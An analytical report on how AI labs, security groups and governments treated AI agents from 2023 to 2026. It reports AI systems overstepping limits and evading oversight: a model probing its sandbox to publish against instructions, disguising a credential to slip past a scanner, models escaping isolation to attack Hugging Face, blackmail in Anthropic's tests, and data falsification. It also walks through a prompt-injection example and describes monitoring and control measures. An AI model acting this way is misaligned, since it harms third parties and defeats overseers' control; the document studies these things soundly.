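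This second framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI addressed autonomy and manipulation again in a document it wrote for regulators, while the Preparedness Framework remained its own account of which dangers were most serious.

### Did the products push autonomy aside?

The dates make an awkward pattern.

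| Date | Framework | Closest category to agents | What it called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | autonomous replication | stronger safeguards, or a pause in training |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI, beta | model autonomy | no release above medium risk, no further development above high |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1 | autonomy | a response plan |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic, version 2 | AI research; autonomy checkpoint | stronger security; more testing |
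| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | machine learning research; deceptive models | stronger security; monitoring |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | AI self-improvement | security controls at high; a halt at critical until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | long-range autonomy; replication | mainly research |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | AI-accelerated research | published risk reports |
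| May 2026 | OpenAI, governance framework | loss of control | no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

Anthropic replaced its replication threshold a week before it released computer use. Google dropped its autonomy category two months after announcing a model for the "agentic era". OpenAI demoted autonomy three months after launching Operator, the same month it released its first coding agent called Codex. A skeptic could say the companies stopped treating autonomy as a danger when they began selling autonomous products.

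There is no direct evidence for this. The companies gave other reasons, and the old thresholds would not have blocked these products anyway. Operator needed a person to help it enter a password, so it could not have run a business and rented servers for copies of itself. OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed the release of models rated medium, a level that covered chains of actions and simple coding.

A likelier explanation is that experience with real agents made "autonomy" look too broad. In 2023, few models could finish a long task, so it was reasonable to treat planning, coding, earning money and escaping as parts of one distant ability. By 2025, models were improving at these skills at very different rates. Companies could sell coding ability, test it well and see how it might speed up their own research, whereas self-replication had no market and it was unclear what the copies would do next.

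OpenAI's 2023 scale included a level for moderately capable agents, and the company promised to update a scorecard as models moved up the scale. The 2025 version kept only the high and critical levels because, OpenAI said, the lower two had played no practical role. That was true for release decisions, but without the lower levels, the framework no longer gave outsiders a scale for tracking a model's progress from single actions to chains of actions to open-ended work, just as products were making that progress.

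### The model that kept trying

In spring 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model it had built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. On July 20, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described things the model did that OpenAI's tests had not prepared the company for.

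One task, part of a public contest, was to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, although its sandbox was supposed to prevent this. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and published its work. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

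OpenAI withdrew the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's model had published company research against instructions, and OpenAI could not undo the disclosure, although nobody was hurt and the contest probably benefited.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had solved its problem and tried to get their private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the login credential it was using so that the scanner would not recognize it. It openly stated this purpose in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

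OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was inadequate for a model that might take thousands. Each action can look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. Most agent products used approval prompts and lists of forbidden actions, which check actions individually, and a persistent model can learn what these controls miss.

The company suspended access to the model. Before restoring it, the company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, because failing to retain them had contributed to the failures. It also added a monitor that checks the whole course of a task and can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

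OpenAI tested the monitor on a small set of the earlier situations. It caught considerably more of the bad behavior than the old safeguards had, though OpenAI published no rate. The company rated everything the monitor missed as low severity. In one of these cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The low rating seems questionable here, since the command failed only because it timed out before it ran.

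### The Hugging Face incident

When that report appeared, OpenAI had been dealing with a more serious incident for two weeks. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, several models escaped the environment meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and then part of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running the models with reduced safeguards to see their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

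A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes the investigation OpenAI published on August 26. Most of the activity under investigation came from a research model OpenAI had no plans to release, about the size of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but they left messages for each other on a shared internal service and reached the Internet through it. On July 4 the service became unstable and stopped, and the next day OpenAI began to treat the problem as a security incident. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote their own reports.

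OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models that employees were using and on the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

This was close to the danger OpenAI's framework had described in April 2025, that models could get past sandboxing and monitoring. But the framework's main checks were meant to decide whether a model was ready for release or wide internal use, and this model caused the damage before anyone had to make that decision.

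### The pauses of August and September

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It announced stricter security requirements along with the finding and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Whether this honored the original promise depends on whether requirements written so quickly can count as adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became critical, but it had not yet done so.

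Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research systems. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety.

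The Hugging Face incident was clearly one of the main causes of OpenAI's new safeguards, even if some of the work had begun earlier. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own post it named the incident and the findings about Astra as the two developments that had added urgency. It also said that immediately after the incident it had suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the Internet.

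The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use of tools. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity as it writes each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI systems, which review the actions and reasoning as a whole. If these systems find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert OpenAI's staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

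OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Constantin overstates this by calling it a fifth of the machine, because the percentage doesn't apply to computing that OpenAI leaves unmonitored. The expense is still large, and it is better evidence of a change in priorities than the wording of any policy.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level of cybersecurity risk, the company's highest. It was the first model that OpenAI had placed at that level. Because of the risk, OpenAI delayed the release and added safeguards, but it still released the model later that month.

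A second pause began on September 20. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent working on a training task had found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that. It then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it added two independent layers of protection.

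Compared with July, the monitoring had worked, but stopping was slow. During this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It acknowledged that these documents could not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

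### The November rules

OpenAI's 2025 framework organized safeguards mainly by what a model could do. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, organizes them by the stage of the model's life cycle. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

- Research: OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an Internet connection and relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the Internet, the system stops the work automatically.
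- Internal use: employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the Internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI relies more on tests of the model's behavior, on filters against dangerous requests, and on watching for leaks of confidential information.
- Public release: the company adds wider testing, with outside testers for its most capable models, and investigates misuse afterwards.

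OpenAI considers the move to internal use a major change in risk, 日本時事新聞 reports. The security rules in the 2023 beta were mostly meant to prevent theft of a dangerous model. With internal use, OpenAI also had to consider what the model might do to the company itself.

OpenAI gave several reasons for controlling research so tightly. Research models have not finished the safety training that a public model gets. They take enormous numbers of actions during training, and people don't look at each one. Researchers also sometimes build far larger systems than any customer would use. OpenAI's example was a group of 10,000 agents assembled to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

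The company can also now stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. This would have saved little of the two and a half hours in September if most of that time was spent deciding what to do. The automatic stop is more useful in a case like that because it does not require a decision.

These are all OpenAI's descriptions of its own systems. The company also decides when a model has reached a threshold and whether the model's safeguards are good enough. Under the 2025 framework, an internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders may reject it, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

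### "Agentic", "long-horizon" and "with tools"

OpenAI's vocabulary partly changed over these three years. Its 2023 framework used the term "autonomy". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI used "agentic" for the systems that made an update necessary and "long-horizon" for the series of actions that long-range autonomy would involve. In its July 2026 report on the model that kept trying, it described models as "long-horizon" and "long-running" throughout, and didn't call them agentic.

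The newer term, "long-horizon," suited the problem better than "agentic" because it at least refers to how long the model kept working, which is what had changed. Earlier models could also use tools and choose their next steps, so they were just as agentic by most definitions, but they stopped when they met an obstacle. The new model caused trouble because it went on for an hour.

But OpenAI was still using the word "agentic" on August 7, when it wrote that it was monitoring "all agentic applications" of Astra. On August 18 it described the August 7 requirement as covering all use of Astra "with tools". The second wording is much easier to follow, because an engineer deciding whether a training run needs a monitor can check whether the run uses tools but may not know how agentic it is.

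Other words for the slowdown were also becoming common. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the leading companies had settled on "pacing", a milder term than "stopping", and had signed a joint letter under that name.

OpenAI's rule about tools also covers systems that Anthropic would not call agents. If the model is capable enough, the policy requires a monitor even for a test built as a fixed workflow with a single web search.

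## Which risks gained attention, and which lost it?

Between 2023 and 2026, prompt injection, destructive actions and models that exceed their instructions gained the most attention. Bias and disinformation no longer had their own sections in some prominent safety documents, although research on both continued. Agents explain much of the increased attention to the first three risks, but little of the reduced coverage of bias and disinformation. One of the largest new concerns, the effect of chatbots on teenagers, did not arise from agents.

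### Two system cards from one company

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023 and another with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The first, an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, lists twelve risks, beginning with hallucinations, which are false or nonsensical statements that a model presents as fact. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* opens with seven safety points, none of which concerns hallucinations or bias. The table gives the approximate length, in characters, of each card's discussion of each risk, excluding appendices that OpenAI later added to the Astra card.

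| Subject | GPT-4 card, 2023 | Astra card, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Bias | 5,400 | no section |
| Harmful text | 6,000, about half of it example prompts | 3,000 |
| Disinformation | 3,200 | no section |
| Prompt injection | no section | 3,000 |
| Misaligned or power-seeking behavior | 4,700 | 32,000 |
| Whether monitors can detect misbehavior | no section | 46,000 |
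| Users under 18 | no section | 3,500 |

The section on false statements shrank even though the Astra card is much longer overall. This is reasonable because hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2023, OpenAI warned that fewer errors could make the remaining ones more dangerous because people would stop checking. That argument still applies, but it takes up less of the card.

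OpenAI also now files some false statements under deception that would probably have counted as hallucinations in 2023, because people cannot supervise a model that misreports its own work. In one of the alignment tests in the Astra card, OpenAI gives a model a task that requires searching, but with a broken search tool, and records whether the model admits in its answer that the tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%.

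Misaligned behavior was already a concern in 2023, when it got nearly as much space as bias, but the evidence was thinner. In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

By 2026 OpenAI could measure misbehavior by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior by Astra in 34 of them and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra, without asking first, took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

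OpenAI also tested the models in simulated workplaces designed to tempt them into mistakes. Astra caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.8%. Instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation reduced these figures to 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra took no destructive actions with or without the instructions. The instructions did not reduce its rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them, and they can only work when a model recognizes that an action needs permission.

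The two cards reflect what worried OpenAI when it wrote them. In 2023 the company acknowledged that its way of choosing testers probably favored risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". By September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had built several of the new tests in response to it. The Astra card is also unusually detailed, and most products in the AI Agent Index had no system card of their own.

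### How prompt injection works

Simon Willison gave prompt injection its name in September 2022, before companies were selling language models as agents. The attack is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. A harmless version goes like this:

1. A user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's messages.
2. The program fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input, after the user's request.
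3. One message, an invitation to an office party, ends with a line in white letters on a white background. It tells any AI assistant to reply that the recipient will bring forty cupcakes.
4. The model has learned to follow instructions in its input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell that this line is material to summarize and not a command from the user.
5. The model writes a tool call that sends the reply, and the program carries it out.

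If the assistant can only read email, the user sees an odd remark about cupcakes in a summary and ignores it. If it has write access, meaning it can change something outside the conversation, the organizer now expects forty cupcakes and the user may not find out until the party. With write access, the assistant can act on a bad answer before anyone reads it. An attacker can use the same method to steal an account by asking for a password-reset email instead of cupcakes.

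An assistant that can load a web page or an image can leak a secret without permission to send messages, by including the secret in the address it requests. In 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found that year in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined all three. An attacker could send an email that made Copilot leak company data without anyone clicking anything.

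Models now resist these attacks much better. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. But attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried a thousand times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on a harder set of 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker who made 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

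Always-on agents face more of this risk because they read whatever arrives. OpenAI tested its Dots agents with 100 simulated inboxes, each of which received 166 malicious emails and 334 ordinary ones. None of the attacks worked, which is encouraging, but with only 100 inboxes tested, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per inbox.

### From "excessive agency" to a list for agents

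The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit whose lists of common software weaknesses many security teams use as checklists. In 2023 it published a top ten for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first and "excessive agency" eighth. OWASP traced excessive agency to three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In its example, an assistant only needs to read a user's email but uses a plugin that can also send it, so an attacker's message could make the assistant send spam. The simplest remedy is a plugin that can only read email.

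OWASP moved excessive agency up to sixth place in its next list, released in November 2024, and expanded the entry because more applications were using agentic designs. The same list replaced the entry on overreliance with one on misinformation. At least among these security specialists, concern about agents and false statements rose together.

On December 9, 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists all ten. Most have a rough equivalent in the 2023 list.

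| Agentic risk, December 2025 | Closest entry in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | prompt injection |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | excessive agency |
| Identity and privilege abuse | excessive agency |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Unexpected code execution | insecure output handling |
| Memory and context poisoning | training data poisoning |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | none |
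| Cascading failures | none |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | overreliance |
| Rogue agents | none |

The equivalents are only approximate. Poisoned training data affects a model before release, while a poisoned memory can be a note that an agent saves today and acts on next week. Goal hijack is also broader than a single injected command. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions. Cascading failures occur when one agent's mistake spreads to other agents that rely on it.

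Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* connects the list to three incidents from 2025. One was EchoLeak. In another, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installs. Amazon said the attack did not damage any customer's systems. In the third, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything.

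Only the Replit product was mainly known as an agent. The other two were a "copilot" and an "assistant", but both could reach valuable data or run commands. Keren Katz, who co-led work on the list and works for Tenable, warned that companies were exposed "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments". Tenable sells security products, so it benefits from this worry, but a security team that checked only products with "agent" in their descriptions would have missed two of the three.

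### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested whether models would act against their own employer. They gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the best-known version, the model's instructions told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, though nobody suggested that the model use the affair against him.

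Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the situation. In an adapted version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. With neither a planned replacement nor a conflict over goals, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. An explicit instruction not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

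Critics called the scenario contrived because the model had only a few emails to read, two of them fit together too neatly, and the harmless options seemed unlikely to work. In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI to the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. Lynch and colleagues had acknowledged that their scenarios were artificial and said they knew of no such behavior in real use. They wanted to find this kind of failure before companies gave models more access and less supervision.

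Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as play-acting, since a model playing along with an obvious fiction should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that it was being tested. But what a model writes about its situation may not explain what it does. The rates also do not indicate how often blackmail would happen in an ordinary office, where the experiments' conditions rarely coincide. The experiments do show that the safety training of several companies had not ruled it out.

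Anthropic later reported that its models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. But such results have become harder to trust. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, though, Astra remarked on being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo had only three days for its work and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence in either direction.

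The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results. It gave Astra very hard simulated hacking exercises with what looked like an accidental connection to the Internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into another project. When the rules more explicitly forbade using the Internet, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. All of the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility.

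The objection that the scenarios were contrived lost some of its force in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The models seriously harmed a real outside company while pursuing an assigned task, though they did not blackmail anyone and, as far as is known, were not trying to avoid replacement.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Before that, the public saw what agents might do with few restrictions. OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, runs on a user's computer and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp. It can read and send email, run commands and install "skills" written by other people. It became very popular in late January 2026. Its makers described it as a personal AI assistant.

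On January 28, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network where OpenClaw agents could post and people were only supposed to watch. The agents discussed their memories, complained about their owners and appeared to found a religion, and some observers saw the beginnings of a machine society. The strangest posts are poor evidence of what models do when left alone, because people could tell their agents what to post or pose as agents themselves. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

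Wiz made this discovery because Moltbook had left its database open. Anyone who found it could read private messages and about 35,000 email addresses, take over any agent's account and rewrite posts. This was an ordinary mistake in setting up a website, but agents made it more dangerous. Moltbook told each agent to fetch new instructions from the site every few hours, so someone who controlled the site could have sent commands to a very large number of personal computers at once.

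Malicious skills were a more immediate problem. In early February, the security company Koi found 341 of them among 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public collection, about one in eight. Many posed as useful tools and tried to get users to install password-stealing software.

Two accidents that month involved no attacker. In one, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and the instruction to wait got lost. The agent began deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

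In the other case, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent researched his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI. Its owner later said he had not told it to write the post, though he had given it a combative personality. Like the executive in Anthropic's scenario, Shambaugh had blocked an agent's task, and the agent responded by attacking his reputation.

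These episodes showed, as lab tests could not have, that many people will give an agent their email, files and passwords if it is useful enough, including people who know the risks well.

### Two editions of a safety report

Governments requested the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research, after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Independent experts write it, led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The January 2025 edition included companies' investment in agents among its key findings (Bengio, 2025). Page numbers in the tables of contents show how the treatment of risks changed in the next edition.

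| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 pages | no section |
| Manipulation | 5 pages | 7 pages |
| Cyberattacks | 7 pages | 7 pages |
| Reliability | 4 pages | 5 pages |
| Loss of control | 10 pages | 8 pages |
| All risks | about 95 pages | about 51 pages |

Loss of control received two fewer pages, but its share of the discussion of risks rose from about a tenth to about a sixth. Manipulation's share grew more, from about 5% to 14%, so in this case attention to agents did not reduce attention to persuasion. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework a year earlier.

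The report no longer treats bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as separate subjects. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel with a broader remit. They do not give agents as the reason, but a focus on the frontier favors risks from whatever the newest models can do, and in 2025 that increasingly meant acting with little supervision. It gives less attention to problems such as bias in a hiring program, which can do a great deal of harm without any new capability.

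Neither edition has a section devoted to agents. Both describe agents as making older problems worse. For example, an unreliable model is more dangerous as an agent because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

### Did work on bias and persuasion shrink?

Research on responsible AI kept growing at least through 2024. Stanford University's AI Index counted 992 papers on the subject at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 29%. The count includes privacy, transparency and security as well as fairness, so it could have risen even if research on one of them slowed.

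The evidence for persuasion is clearer. In December 2025, *Science* published a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with 19 language models. The techniques that made the models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study was one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion to date, and it appeared when enthusiasm for agents was near its height.

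OpenAI also continued some of this work outside its system cards. It publishes reports on influence operations that use its models, and in October 2025 it released a test for political bias in ChatGPT. Its GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, still included a bias test, seven months after the company launched Operator. Someone who read only the Astra card would therefore overestimate the decline. But once a subject is moved out of the system card, OpenAI no longer has to report on it each time it releases a model.

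Politics probably explains more of the decline in attention to risks such as bias and misinformation than the rise of agents does. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July the US government called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from its standards agency's guidance on AI risk. Both decisions affected what officials and companies chose to emphasize, and had little to do with whether models could use tools.

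Staffing and budget figures would be better evidence than counts of pages and papers, but AI companies rarely publish them by type of risk. From the available evidence, it seems more likely that bias and disinformation lost official standing than that work on them collapsed.

### Chatbots and teenagers

Agents did not crowd out other concerns in 2025, as the risks of plain conversation with chatbots also drew considerable attention. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Another mother, Megan Garcia, had sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son.

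Regulators and companies responded quickly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots, parents testified before the US Senate, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. In November Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI had estimated in October that 0.15% of its about 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

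The harm came from text that a person read, often over months of conversation, and required no tools, long tasks or autonomy. OpenAI had foreseen part of it, since the GPT-4 system card listed advice or encouragement for self-harm first among the kinds of harmful content. But the tests in the card mostly used single prompts, and its section on overreliance covered people trusting wrong answers, not emotional dependence.

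By 2026 both omissions had become subjects for testing. OpenAI now simulates long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which the simulated user adapts to the model's replies. For users under 18, it tests six kinds of content and trains the model not to take part in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The section on teenagers is slightly longer than the one on prompt injection. Both are far shorter than the sections on alignment and monitoring, though length is a poor measure of effort. Companies also changed their products for teenagers and lost users as a result.

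### Incidents, access and the word

Concern over teenagers came from deaths and lawsuits, and it would have grown even if no one had used the word "agent". The Hugging Face attack similarly forced OpenAI to test for behavior it had not been measuring. Prompt injection became urgent because companies connected models to email and files, and it affected products called copilots and assistants as much as those called agents.

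The word more plausibly influenced how people grouped these problems. A security team could have dealt with excess permissions, poisoned memory and leaked passwords separately, as the 2023 list did. OWASP's list for agentic applications put them on one checklist, and thinking of agents as a category made it natural to ask what would happen when agents interacted.

That led OWASP to include at least one risk early. "Insecure inter-agent communication" appeared on its list seven weeks before Moltbook opened and seven months before OpenAI's models left messages for one another on an internal service. OpenAI tested for the problem only after that incident. In its test, a model finds a message board where other agents seem to ask it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none.

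## How have governments defined and regulated agents?

By late 2026, governments were using the word "agent" in guidance, standards work and industrial policy, but few binding duties depended on the term. The laws that cover agents mostly apply to "AI systems", "models" or automated contracts, and some are decades old.

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy one water filter for under $40, and it orders a box of twelve for $400, all the wrong size, using the user's saved card. The shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered. In a 2023 white paper, OpenAI argued that at least one party should be accountable for every loss like this. In Singapore, the United States, the European Union and China, the user would mostly have to rely on ordinary contract, consumer and payment law.

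### Singapore's framework

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced a framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry, MDDI, called it the first framework in the world to offer a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and revised it that spring after hearing from more than 60 companies.

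IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what defines an AI agent". It describes agents as usually having some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps toward a user's goal. This would be a poor definition for a law with penalties, because "some" independence could include many ordinary workflows. The imprecision matters little in this framework because most of IMDA's advice depends on what a particular system can do.

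IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide what to do. A coding agent that can read any file but change none has a small action-space, even if it plans freely. IMDA describes the risks of agents as familiar risks of software and language models that appear in new places. For example, a chatbot that invents an inventory figure gives its reader false information, while a supply chain agent that invents one might order far too much stock.

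The framework recommends hard limits over instructions. If an agent should not use a tool, the company should block the tool, because telling the model not to use it is less reliable. Users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that someone is accountable for it.

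IMDA also wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. Users could set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. IMDA recognizes that people may approve everything out of habit, so it suggests monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

One of its case studies shows how a company can apply this advice. Dayos, a Singapore software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It diagnoses the problem in another 30%, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

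Following the framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Ignoring the advice breaks no new rule, though a court might consider it when deciding whether a company was careful. The framework is written for organizations. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a home computer is both deployer and user, and may have no company to turn to if the agent buys the wrong thing.

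### American standards and bills

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a program on AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents that can work for hours, write code, manage email and "shop for goods". NIST was concerned that businesses would be slow to adopt agents that were unreliable or could not work with one another. It asked for public comments on agent security and on how agents should prove their identity and authority.

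NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary, with industry leading the work on standards. The research on identity could still help in the water filter example. If a shop could check whom an agent was buying for and its spending limit, the shop could refuse a $400 order when the limit was $40.

NIST's program is a fairly clear example of the word "agent" affecting government work, because NIST organized its research and consultations around agents as a category and gave agents as its reason. The program did not change anyone's legal duties.

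The strongest proposals in Congress concern "models" rather than agents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

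The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

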